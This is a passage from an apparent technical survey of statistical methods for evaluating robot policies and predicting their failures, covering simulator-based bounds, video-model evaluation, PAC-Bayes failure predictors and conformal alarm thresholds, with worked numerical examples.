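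The guarantee holds for a real robot only if the simulator reproduces the real distribution of outcomes exactly, which Vincent and colleagues acknowledge never quite happens. If the real failure rate is at most *α* higher than the simulated one, they add *α* to the bound to make it valid for the real robot. For example, 299 simulated runs without a failure and an *α* of 5 percentage points give a bound of 6%. Ten times as many failure-free runs lower it only to 5.1%.

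The suggested ways to choose *α* are to draw on past experience or to compare simulated with real runs. However, an estimate from a few hardware runs has its own sampling error, which the corrected bound doesn't account for.

### Pairing simulated runs with real ones

SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, includes that sampling error in its calculation. It estimates a policy's average score, where each run scores between 0 for no grasp and 1 for a completed task. The researchers run the policy in *n* real scenes and in simulated copies of the same scenes, then in *N* further simulated scenes. If *Y* is a real score and *f* the matching simulated score, the estimate is

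(1/*n*) Σ (over the *n* pairs) (*Y* − *f*) + (1/(*n* + *N*)) Σ (over all simulated scenes) *f*

The first term, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error, and the second is the average simulated score. Suppose the policy scores 0.70 on average in 60 real scenes and 0.60 in their simulated copies. If the average over all simulated scenes is 0.62, the estimate for the real robot is 0.10 + 0.62 = 0.72.

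SureSim gives this estimate a confidence interval that is valid for any finite number of runs. The real runs correct for the simulator's errors, so a poor simulator doesn't invalidate the interval, but it can make the interval too wide to be useful.

The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual scenes. With many simulated runs, the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from how much *Y* − *f* varies between pairs. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, *Y* − *f* varies less than *Y* alone only when the correlation between the two scores is above 0.5.

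The SureSim experiments used a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, each modeled in 3D from a single photograph. The first policy was a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It was trained to put a tomato on a plate, then tested on the other objects. The second policy was π0, a VLA trained further on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 paired trials and a 90% confidence level.

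| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulated scenes reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16, a modest reduction that still leaves about eight points on either side of the estimate. In the third case, π0 did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. This problem could become common as policies improve.

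More simulation can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 60 pairs. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated scenes for π0, the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000.

The proof also assumes that the paired and extra scenes come from the same population. In the experiment, the extra objects came from separate libraries of 3D models, and the researchers removed objects with no counterpart in the real collection. The published intervals therefore depend on how closely the two collections match.

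### Running the policy inside a video model

Building a physics simulator for every kitchen takes a lot of work, and inaccurate contact forces remain a problem. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used a video generator instead. They fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate the images that would follow from the current images and a sequence of planned robot poses.

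The policy runs in a closed loop with this model. The policy outputs an action chunk, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would show, and the policy computes the next chunk from those images. This avoids a weakness of the world-model comparison described earlier, which required the full action sequence beforehand.

Choromanski and colleagues used generated video to evaluate eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the video showed a success. The method ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. For comparison, they ran more than 1,600 real trials, including the tests under changed conditions.

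For those tests, an image editor altered the first overhead image, and another version of Veo generated matching images for the other cameras. The changes were a coloured cloth in the background, a small or large soft toy on the table, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The researchers then recreated the scenes with real props. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that toys would affect success least and an unfamiliar object most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions.

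The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana. In another generated scene, the policy was told to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand. The policy did the same in a real test with props, so the video had revealed a danger without putting anyone at risk.

The predicted success rates have no statistical guarantee. Wan and colleagues point out that a policy looks better than it is if the generated run succeeds where the real one would fail. The predicted rates here were too low on average, but Choromanski and colleagues also found videos in which an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

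SureSim could take its simulated scores from video runs, which its developers suggest as future work. The rectifier would correct success rates that are consistently too low. However, SureSim's savings depend on how well the video model predicts individual runs, and a correlation of 0.86 between average success rates doesn't show that it predicts them well.

### Forecasting from edited images

RoboART, the method in *Predictive Red Teaming*, also skips the simulated run, using only images from the start of ordinary runs. An image editor produces four altered versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the one that best matches the requested change or discards all four.

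The method then compares the policy's internal encoding of each edited image with its encodings of ordinary images. An edited image counts as an anomaly if even the most similar ordinary images are too far away. RoboART sets the distance threshold so that the share of ordinary images counted as anomalies equals the policy's known failure rate. For a policy that normally succeeds in 65% of runs, 35% of ordinary images would count as anomalies. If 90% of the edited images with a new table height counted as anomalies, the predicted success rate at that height would be 10%.

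In the hardware trials described earlier, the average gap between predicted and real success rates was 0.19 for one diffusion policy and 0.10 for the other.

RoboART can set its threshold by conformal prediction, but that only limits how often it flags ordinary images. The link between unusual images and failed runs is a hypothesis, so no guarantee covers the predicted success rate. For example, a strange background may be harmless, while a mug that is heavier than usual could cause a failure even though it looks the same in the first image.

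The forecasts were still useful for deciding what training data to collect. The researchers collected new demonstrations in the three conditions with the worst predicted performance and trained the policy further. Its success rate rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five in conditions without new data.

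## Failure predictors with PAC-Bayes error bounds

Failure counts from trial runs can be used to bound how often a policy fails, but not to predict which run will fail. Farid and colleagues trained a neural network to predict failure during a run from the robot's sensor readings, and they proved an upper bound on how often its predictions are wrong. The policy can be a black box because training the predictor requires only the sensor readings from past runs and a success or failure label for each run.

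An engineer could bound a finished predictor's error rate with the binomial formula, but the rollouts used for this can't also train the predictor. With PAC-Bayes theory, the same rollouts can both train the predictor and bound its error, but the bound includes a penalty that grows with how far training has changed the predictor.

### Turning a rollout into one data point

PAC-Bayes bounds come from supervised learning, where a program learns to label independent examples such as photographs. The images in a rollout are correlated, and the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the difficulties of using the bounds for learned behaviour.

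*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) avoids the difficulty by treating each whole environment as one example. The environment includes everything outside the robot that affects the run, such as the obstacles, the shape of the mug or a gust of wind, as well as the random starting state. A fixed policy therefore always produces the same rollout in the same environment, and independent environments give independent rollouts.

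Majumdar and colleagues used PAC-Bayes bounds to train policies. With 1,000 simulated environments, they obtained a guaranteed average success rate of 88.6% for a small drone avoiding obstacles, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 hardware trials. That guarantee requires control over the policy's training. Farid and colleagues left the policy fixed and applied the bounds to the failure predictor.

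Let *y* be 1 if the rollout fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *ŷ*ₜ be 1 if the predictor warns at step *t*. The predictor's error in one environment is

error = 1 if (max over *t* < *T*_fail of *ŷ*ₜ) ≠ *y*, and 0 otherwise

where *T*_fail is the step at which the failure happens. The maximum is 1 if the predictor warned at least once in that time, so the whole rollout contributes a single 0 or 1, like one photograph with a right or wrong label.

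### A prior and a posterior over predictors

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over predictors. Farid and colleagues give every weight of the neural network its own normal distribution, so drawing all the weights at random produces one predictor. The engineer fixes one such distribution, the prior, without using the *N* rollouts that will enter the bound. Training on those rollouts then produces another distribution, the posterior. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of rollouts, every posterior satisfies

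average error in new environments ≤ average error in the *N* rollouts + √((KL + ln(2√*N*/*δ*)) / (2*N*))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior and is zero if the two are identical. The bound is valid even if the prior is not a correct belief, but a bad prior makes the bound loose because training has to move the posterior a long way.

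Suppose *N* is 10,000, *δ* is 0.01 and KL is 20. The logarithm is 9.9, so the fraction is 29.9/20,000, or about 0.0015, and its square root is about 0.039. If the predictors err in 9% of the *N* rollouts on average, the engineer can be 99% confident that they err in at most 12.9% of new environments. The table shows the added term for other values at the same confidence.

| Rollouts in the bound | KL = 0 | KL = 20 | KL = 200 |
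|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 0.371 | above 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.120 | 0.323 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.102 |

A KL of 20 is small for a neural network. If training leaves the variances unchanged, KL is half the sum of the squared shifts of all the weights, each measured in standard deviations. In a network with 1,000 weights, the KL reaches 20 when every weight moves by 0.2 standard deviations. With a million weights, it reaches 20 when each moves by only about 0.006 standard deviations.

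Farid and colleagues therefore trained the prior as well, on a separate set of rollouts, so that it was centred on a useful predictor. Starting from this prior, they then trained on the *N* rollouts to minimise the bound. Gradient descent can't directly minimise an error that jumps from 0 to 1, so they used a smooth substitute during training. They computed the final bound from the actual errors, so it remains valid.

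The inequality holds for every posterior at once, so an engineer can train several posteriors from the same prior and keep the one with the lowest bound. This choice needs no correction, unlike the choice among 20 tested policies.

The guarantee covers only the average error over the posterior, so it suits a robot that draws a new predictor for each environment. If an engineer draws one predictor and keeps it, its error rate could be above the average. For example, if the average error is 12.8%, up to half of the draws could have an error rate of 25.6%.

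### When the most accurate predictor misses failures

In the two-number example from the first section, a run fails if *o* + *e* is at least 1. This happens in 12.5% of runs, and the most accurate predictor never warns. When failures are more common, the most accurate predictor still misses some of them, but a smaller share. If a run fails when *o* + *e* is at least a threshold *c* between 0 and 1, the most accurate predictor warns whenever *o* is at least *c*, and its miss rate is 1/(2 − *c*)².

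| Threshold *c* | Runs that fail | Miss rate of the most accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 44% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 100% |

Farid and colleagues replace the total error with a weighted sum, *λ* times the false alarm rate plus (1 − *λ*) times the miss rate. The miss rate is computed only over failed rollouts, so it doesn't lose weight when failures are rare. Setting *λ* to 0 bounds the miss rate alone, and setting it to 1 bounds the false alarm rate alone.

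The proof needs an extra step, because nobody knows the true share of failures and the share in the sample varies by chance. They replace it with a lower bound *p*₁ that holds with high probability, and do the same for the share of successes. For the miss rate, the term added to the training error becomes

(5/3) √((1 − *p*) ln(2/*δ*) / (*Np*)) + *R*/*p*₁

where *R* is the square root from the basic bound and *p* is the smaller of the two lower bounds. With the same 10,000 rollouts and a KL of 20, this term is about 0.12 if *p*₁ is 50%, 0.22 if it is 25% and 0.50 if it is 10%. At 1% it is above 1, so the bound carries no information.

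Farid and colleagues remark that achieving a given bound takes only a fixed number of rollouts with the rarer outcome. Their formula doesn't quite support this, since it adds 0.26 to the bound when 1,000 of 2,000 rollouts fail, but 0.50 when 1,000 of 10,000 do. Applying the basic bound to the failed rollouts alone would make the remark true. Those rollouts are independent draws from the environments in which the policy fails, so 1,000 of them add 0.12 regardless of the number of successes.

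Even so, a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs needs about a million runs to produce 1,000 failures. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful statistical guarantees are difficult to obtain for such reliable policies. The policies in their experiments failed in 12% to 51% of runs.

### Tests on a drone and a mug-grasping arm

The drone's policy used a depth image to choose a prerecorded manoeuvre. In the standard setting, obstacles were in random places. In the occluded setting, more obstacles were hidden behind others, and the drone flew curved paths that could run into them. The predictor took the four latest depth images as input, and a warning made the drone stop and land. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 for the bound.

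In the grasping test, an arm with a camera on its wrist moved toward a mug in five steps and closed its gripper on the last step. A rollout failed if the arm didn't lift the mug, or if the gripper pressed on it with more than 20 N before the grasp, for instance when a finger came down on the rim. The simulated mugs had 50 shapes in random sizes and colours. Farid and colleagues tested three versions of the policy from different stages of its training, with 5,000 environments for each prior and 5,000 for each bound.

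| Setting | Policy failure rate | Bound on predictor error | Error in simulation | Errors on hardware | Highest miss rate the bound permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 | 51% |
| Drone, occluded | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 | 30% |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 | 70% |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 | 58% |
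| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 | 29% |

In simulation, every bound held and was less than three percentage points above the measured error. The last column divides the bound by the policy's failure rate and shows that a bound on total error can be a weak guarantee. For the best mug policy, a predictor that never warned would have an error rate of 12.4%. The 8.7% bound guarantees that the trained predictor does better, but a predictor that missed 70% of failures and never raised a false alarm would also satisfy it. For this reason, Farid and colleagues also computed separate bounds on the rates of missed failures and false alarms, and the rates they measured in simulation followed those bounds closely.

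On hardware, the predictor warned in time in all 11 drone trials that would have ended in a crash, and raised three false alarms in 19 successful trials. With the mugs, it caught 21 of 23 failures and raised eight false alarms in 67 successful trials.

The middle mug policy's predictor erred in 13.3% of hardware trials, slightly above its bound of 13.0%. Farid and colleagues suggest that the small number of trials and differences between simulated and real images could explain this. Chance alone would be enough to explain it, since a predictor with a true error rate of exactly 13% makes at least four errors in 30 trials more than half the time. Such small samples can't confirm the bounds either. At 95% confidence, two errors in 30 trials are compatible with a true error rate of almost 20%, more than twice the best policy's bound.

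The proof doesn't formally extend to these hardware trials. The 18 real mugs, tested in six sets of three with five trials per set, weren't drawn from the population of simulated mugs. The drone's depth images were artificial on hardware as well as in simulation. During the real flights, a program computed them from obstacle positions measured by motion capture, so the trials didn't test the predictor with a real depth camera.

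The method uses the 20 N limit only to label rollouts. The predictor learned which camera views tend to come before a failed rollout, and its output doesn't distinguish a hard press from a missed grasp or give a force in newtons.

### Reducing the number of rollouts

Farid and colleagues ran the 10,000 mug environments for one policy in simulation, so their bounds describe simulated environments. At two minutes a run, a real arm would need two weeks without a break to do the same. The engineer would also need a label for every run and would have to let the policy fail more than a thousand times.

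An engineer could save hardware time by training the prior in simulation and using real rollouts only for the bound, because the prior can come from any data independent of the *N* rollouts. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) also suggests earlier tasks as a source, since a prior that already contains relevant knowledge keeps KL small. But even if the posterior is identical to the prior, with 100 real rollouts the bound adds almost 20 percentage points to the measured error at 99% confidence.

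A simpler option is to stop training after the prior and test a single predictor on the remaining rollouts. Suppose its error rate on 10,000 fresh rollouts were 10.1%, the simulated rate in the standard drone setting. The binomial bound at 99% confidence would be about 10.8%, compared with the published 12.8%. However, a predictor without the second round of training might err more often, which would raise the bound.

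*Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) points out that holding out data hurts more when data is scarce, so PAC-Bayes should have an advantage there. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) tested this on simple synthetic tasks with around 30 examples. PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with a commonly used test-set bound, but the tightest test-set bounds gave better guarantees. Farid and colleagues set aside half their data for the prior, which gives up much of the benefit of using all the data.

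Adding a few hardware runs to simulation can also improve failure prediction. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) looked for failures that a simulator doesn't reproduce, on a robot arm and a small racing car. A predictor built from simulation alone had measured accuracies of 11% and 36%, and adding a few hardware demonstrations raised them to 89% and 100%. The failures were defined by external conditions of the scenario, so the approach is less general than a predictor that works from camera images.

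SureSim's paired trials could in principle also give a bound, with the predictor's error in each rollout as the score. But they would save hardware runs only if the simulator reproduced the scenes in which the predictor errs, which is hard to do when simulating contact.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a guarantee easier to obtain by certifying only the alarm threshold. They trained a small network to output a failure score, then chose the threshold using separate rollouts and the Learn-then-Test procedure. The procedure tests many candidates and keeps those for which the data show that the false alarm rate is low enough and that enough failures are caught in time. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every threshold it keeps meets both targets. The guarantee needs no KL term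 because the calibration rollouts don't change the network's weights.

The full dataset has 3,180 rollouts, and each calibration set was a tenth of the rollouts from familiar tasks, so at most about 320. At 90% confidence, the procedure found no acceptable threshold in four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the targets for false alarms and detection. In the rest, both targets held on new rollouts of familiar tasks. The guarantee doesn't apply to tasks missing from the calibration data. On those tasks, the false alarm target held in 40% to 86% of the experiments with an acceptable threshold, and the detection target held in 57% to 90%.

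Podolinsky and colleagues also kept labelling costs to about one cent per failed rollout by having a Gemini model judge the videos and mark the moment of failure. Any mistakes in those labels carry over into the guarantee. Their score comes from the policy's internal encodings, so the complete method can't be used with a black-box policy, although Learn-then-Test would work with any score.

Bounding both error rates also makes it possible to bound the share of warnings that are correct. If the false alarm rate is at most *α*, the predictor catches at least a share *β* of failures and a share *π* of runs fail, that share is at least

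*πβ* / (*πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*)

With *α* = 20% and *β* = 50%, at least 71% of warnings are correct if half of all runs fail, but this lower bound drops to 12% if one run in twenty fails. Podolinsky and colleagues report bounds of 58% to 71%, which would be much lower for a reliable policy.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) trains a failure detector only on successful rollouts. This avoids collecting failed rollouts, which are the hardest data to obtain, but without them the detector's miss rate cannot be bounded.

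### Environments from another population

All the bounds above assume that the robot will work in the same population of environments that supplied the rollouts. Farid and colleagues leave other populations to future work. Majumdar and colleagues had already extended their bound for policies to test populations that differ from the training population by a limited amount. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) describes this extension as adding the same constant to the bound for every policy.

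A constant of this kind could also cover a failure predictor. For any error between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 between the training and deployment populations can raise the average error by at most 0.10. However, the engineer would have to know before deployment that the divergence is this small, and it is infinite if the robot meets environments that could never occur in the training population.

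Herceg and Antunes measure the difference between the training environments and the new ones by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn the former into the latter. If this distance is at most *ρ*, and changing the environment by one unit changes the cost of a run by at most *L*, the expected cost rises by at most *Lρ*. For example, if a wind gust 1 m/s stronger pushes a robot at most 3 cm farther off course, and the wind differs by 0.5 m/s on average, the expected deviation rises by at most 1.5 cm. This bound still holds if the new gusts are stronger than any in the training data.

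The method doesn't apply to failure predictors in their current form because it requires a finite *L*, and none exists for an error that jumps from 0 to 1. Moving an obstacle by a millimetre can turn a near miss into a crash and a correct prediction into an error. Another limitation is that Herceg and Antunes derive their explicit bounds for linear systems with linear controllers and test them in a numerical example.

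An engineer who can't bound the change in advance can try to detect it quickly. *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and Majumdar, 2022) presents a test that detects, with guaranteed confidence, changes that affect the robot's performance. In experiments that included a drone flying in wind and among different densities of obstacles, the test needed only a handful of trials and didn't react to changes irrelevant to the task. The robot still has to complete those trials in the new environments, and the old error bound may already be wrong while it does.

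## How conformal prediction calibrates a failure warning

Conformal prediction sets a failure predictor's alarm threshold without changing the predictor. The predictor can be any function that scores a run, with higher scores meaning that failure looks more likely. If the scores predict failure poorly, the guarantee still holds, but the alarm may have to sound in many successful runs.

### A proof from ranks

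In split conformal prediction, the usual version, the engineer trains the predictor on one part of the data and uses the other part, the calibration set, to set the alarm threshold. Suppose the calibration set contains 19 failed runs. The engineer finds the highest score in each run and uses the lowest of these 19 scores as the threshold. In a new run, the alarm sounds as soon as the score reaches that threshold.

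The alarm misses a new failed run only if that run's score stays below all 19 calibration scores. If the new failed run is exchangeable with the old ones, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the probability of a miss is 1/20, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability, because the alarm also sounds when a score equals the threshold.

The argument also works for other positions in the sorted list. With *M* failed runs and the *j*-th lowest score as the threshold, the alarm misses a new failure only if its score is among the *j* lowest of all *M* + 1, so

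miss rate ≤ *j* / (*M* + 1)

With 99 failed runs and a 5% target, the engineer can use the fifth-lowest score as the alarm threshold. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, the robot or how the scores are distributed. Even if the score were a random number, the alarm would miss at most 5% of failures, but it would also sound in about 95% of successful runs.

With fewer than 19 failed runs, even setting the alarm threshold at their lowest score can't guarantee a 5% miss rate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove that if an alarm uses only the rank of the new score among *M* failed runs and guarantees a miss rate of *ε*, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (*M* + 1)*ε*. With ten failed runs and a 5% target, the false alarm rate is therefore at least 45%, however well the score separates failures from successes. They recommend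 about 30 failed runs for a 5% target, which is somewhat more than the minimum of 19.

### Calibrating on failures or on successes

The same proof applies when the alarm is calibrated on successful runs. If an engineer takes 19 successful runs and sets the alarm to sound only when a run scores higher than all of them, a new successful run triggers it with a probability of at most 5%. This limits false alarms but not misses, since an alarm that never sounds would also meet the target. Calibrating on failed runs limits misses instead, but the alarm may then sound on many successful runs, because one that always sounds would never miss a failure.

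Suppose the failed runs have scores from 0.4 to 0.9 and the successful ones from 0.1 to 0.6. Calibrating on the failures puts the threshold at 0.4, so every success that scores between 0.4 and 0.6 causes a false alarm. Calibrating on the successes puts it at 0.6, so the alarm misses the failures between 0.4 and 0.6. Removing this overlap requires a score that better separates failures from successes, because collecting more runs doesn't remove it.

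A calibration set that mixes successful and failed runs bounds neither the false-alarm rate nor the missed-failure rate. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of scores across all runs, about 5% of runs trigger the alarm, but all of those could be successes.

Successful runs are easier to collect than failed ones. A policy that fails in 5% of runs needs about 380 runs to produce 19 failures, or nearly 13 hours at two minutes a run. At a failure rate of 1%, it needs about 1,900 runs. Römer and colleagues calibrate only on successful runs because causing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings. They acknowledge that their guarantee therefore doesn't cover missed failures.

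Because the threshold came only from the failures, the engineer can count how many of the roughly 361 successes among the 380 runs trigger the alarm and apply the holdout bound to that count. If 38 do, the false alarm rate is at most about 14% at 95% confidence.

The miss guarantee doesn't depend on how common failures are, so an engineer can deliberately collect more of them. Luo and colleagues tested this by deleting safe examples from their data, and performance stayed about the same. However, the extra failures have to resemble the ones that will happen later. Failures a technician causes by greasing the mug may score very differently from those the policy causes itself.

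### Warning drivers and checking grasps

Luo and colleagues calibrated two warning systems on unsafe examples. One predicts the paths of other road users and warns the driver if the predicted distance to the nearest one is too small. Road users in the car's direction of travel count as closer than those to the side. Trajectories from the same traffic scene are correlated, so the researchers drew only one from each scene.

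The training data included 50 to 70 unsafe examples from one public driving dataset and about 50 from another. The average miss rates over 100 random splits stayed within the theoretical bound. The false alarm rate on the first dataset was well below 1%.

For grasping, a neural network estimated the chance that a planned grasp of a synthetic object would succeed, so the warning came before the grasp. With a target of missing at most 5% of failures, the system missed 5% and raised false alarms in 11% of successful grasps. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of failures and raised false alarms in 4% of successful grasps. If only one grasp in twenty failed, fewer than a third of the warnings under the 5% target would be correct.

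### Average and high-confidence guarantees

A robot uses one calibration set, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the error rate with that set can differ from the average that the proof bounds. If the 19 failures have unusually high scores, the threshold is too high for as long as the robot uses it.

The true miss rate exceeds 5% only if none of the 19 calibration scores falls in the lowest 5% of all failed-run scores. Each score has a 95% chance of avoiding that range, so if the runs are independent, the chance that all 19 avoid it is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or 14%. Both figures are upper limits, because tied scores can only lower them.

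The table compares three ways of choosing the threshold. The last column assumes a policy that fails in 5% of runs.

| Failed runs | Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% | Total runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest score | 5% | 38% | 14% | 380 |
| 59 | Third-lowest score | 5% | 43% | 6% | 1,180 |
| 59 | Lowest score | 1.7% | 5% | 0.2% | 1,180 |

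With the same average target, more data makes large errors rarer, but the true rate is still above 5% almost half the time. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5% has to use the lowest of 59 scores, which also causes more false alarms.

The true miss rate varies from one calibration set to another, following a beta distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the variance as *α*(1 − *α*)/(*n* + 2) for a target miss rate *α* and *n* failed runs in the calibration set. At a 5% target, the standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points with 19 failed runs and 1.5 with 199. The usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes. The tail determines how often an engineer gets a calibration set that puts the miss rate far above the target.

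A 5% limit at 95% confidence requires 59 failures by the exact calculation in the table, about three times as many as the average guarantee requires. Luo and colleagues give a formula that requires 600, because it uses a general inequality that is loose when errors are rare.

A shared threshold also correlates the errors of different robots. Suppose a company calibrates a threshold on 19 failures and installs it in its whole fleet. The first new failure has a 5% chance of going unnoticed. If that happens, the threshold is probably too high, and the chance of missing the next failure rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. Over 20 new failures, the chance of missing at least three is 12%, compared with 8% if each miss were an independent 5% event.

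Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction between one driver, who will rarely have more than one collision, and a company with many vehicles. They argue that strongly linked misses are unlikely in practice because the miss rate varied little between their data splits. At a target of 6%, its variance was 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. That is more than half the target, so a company might still want the high-confidence version.

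### Thresholds that change during a run

A score often changes with the stage of the task. It might average 0.2 while the gripper approaches the mug and 1.0 during the grasp, when small differences in contact matter more. A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during normal grasps, so it can miss a very unusual approach.

Calibrating a separate threshold for each step gives every step its own chance of raising a false alarm. With ten independent checks and a 5% error rate at each, about 40% of successful runs would trigger the alarm. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually correlated, which makes the real figure lower, but the 5% guarantee still doesn't apply to the whole run.

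A functional conformal band solves this in the way Huang and colleagues did for reachable sets, by recording only the largest deviation in each run. The engineer uses some of the successful calibration runs to estimate the average score and its typical spread at each step. In each remaining run, the deviation is the score's rise above the average, measured in spreads. The ranks of the largest rises give a threshold *q*, and the alarm threshold at step *t* is

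average(*t*) + *q* · spread(*t*)

If the spread is 0.1 during the approach and 0.4 during the grasp, and *q* is 2.5, the thresholds are 0.45 and 2.0. A score of 0.8 triggers the alarm during the approach but not during the grasp. A new successful run crosses the band at some step only if its largest rise exceeds *q*, so the false alarm bound applies to the whole run.

Römer and colleagues compared this kind of band with two simpler thresholds in five environments. They averaged the results over false alarm targets from 1% to 10%.

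| Threshold | Does the bound cover the whole run? | False alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band | Yes | 16% | 72% |
| Constant, from the highest score in each run | Yes | 13% | 59% |
| Separate threshold at each step | No | 35% | 91% |

Even the thresholds with a proof produced more false alarms than their targets allowed. One likely reason is that the tests included conditions absent from the calibration runs, such as blocks of a different size. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated one of their scores on the same runs, although they note that the proof strictly requires separate runs. In the two hardware tasks, they had only ten successful runs each, which is too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%, unless the alarm never sounds.

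A band can also describe the robot's behaviour instead of a failure score. Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, construct intervals that contain the robot's whole future trajectory with a chosen probability, provided the policy stays fixed. They intend these intervals to help an operator decide whether to hand over a task. If a 95% band for the gripper's position stays clear of the obstacle throughout, the probability of a collision is at most 5%.

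### Guaranteeing a minimum warning time

In the proof, an alarm counts as a catch even if it sounds a millisecond before the crash, too late to be useful. To guarantee half a second of warning, the engineer can use the highest score each failed calibration run reached at least half a second before the failure. The rank argument then bounds the share of failures that don't trigger an alarm at least that early. Early signs of failure tend to be weaker, so a longer lead time usually means a lower threshold and more false alarms.

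In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) add a failure warning to a finished policy. The user chooses how far ahead the warning must come and the highest acceptable rate of failures without a timely warning. Katz et al. prove that the actual rate stays below that limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy works, but it requires the calibration and test episodes to be exchangeable.

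They also trained the warning to raise few false alarms. In small problems where the lowest possible false alarm rate can be computed exactly, their method came close to that rate. They tested it in simulation on a walking humanoid and on a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. When they deliberately broke exchangeability, the rate of failures without a timely warning rose fairly gradually.

### Conformal, scenario and holdout bounds

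Dietrich and colleagues compared conformal prediction with the holdout method and with scenario optimisation. Scenario optimisation fits the smallest set that contains the sampled outcomes, except for a few that it may discard to make the set smaller. Suppose the set has *d* adjustable numbers and the method discards *k* of *N* independent samples. For convex problems, at most a share *ε* of new outcomes falls outside the set, with confidence 1 − *β*, if

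C(*k* + *d* − 1, *k*) · Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k* + *d* − 1) C(*N*, *i*) *ε*ⁱ (1 − *ε*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ *β*

An alarm threshold is one adjustable number, so *d* is 1 and the formula reduces to the binomial sum behind the holdout bound. If no samples are discarded, a 5% limit at 95% confidence again requires 59 failed runs, and the threshold is their lowest score.

Scenario optimisation can use the same data to fit and certify a more complicated set, whereas the other two methods need a finished predictor. An ellipse in a plane has five adjustable numbers, which raises the number of samples required from 59 to 181.

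Dietrich and colleagues tested the methods on reachable sets for the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear benchmark. They allowed a one-in-a-billion chance that a bound was wrong. The table gives the upper bound on the share of outcomes outside the set, averaged over 50 trials.

| Samples | Holdout | Conformal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The conformal bound is looser because the comparison derived the target error rate from the number of samples that fell outside the set, whereas conformal prediction requires the engineer to choose that rate before seeing the data. To remain valid, the bound had to hold for all 1,501 possible counts at once, so each count got only 1/1,501 of the permitted error probability. An engineer who decides in advance to use, say, the third-lowest score does not need to split the error probability this way.

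Dietrich and colleagues criticise Lin and Bansal's conformal derivation for learned safe sets for the same reason, since its error rate also came from the observed failures. The binomial formula is still valid as a holdout bound if the engineer fixes the safe set before the test runs.

In another test, with 1,047 samples and a 5% target, scenario optimisation could discard only six samples while keeping the chance of missing the target to one in a billion. The usual conformal threshold leaves 51 outside, because it only has to meet the target on average. Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for a tight error bound on a finished set, and consider conformal prediction useful for adjusting a poor set. A failure alarm can use both, by setting the threshold with conformal prediction on some failed runs and testing it with the holdout method on others.

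### When conditions change

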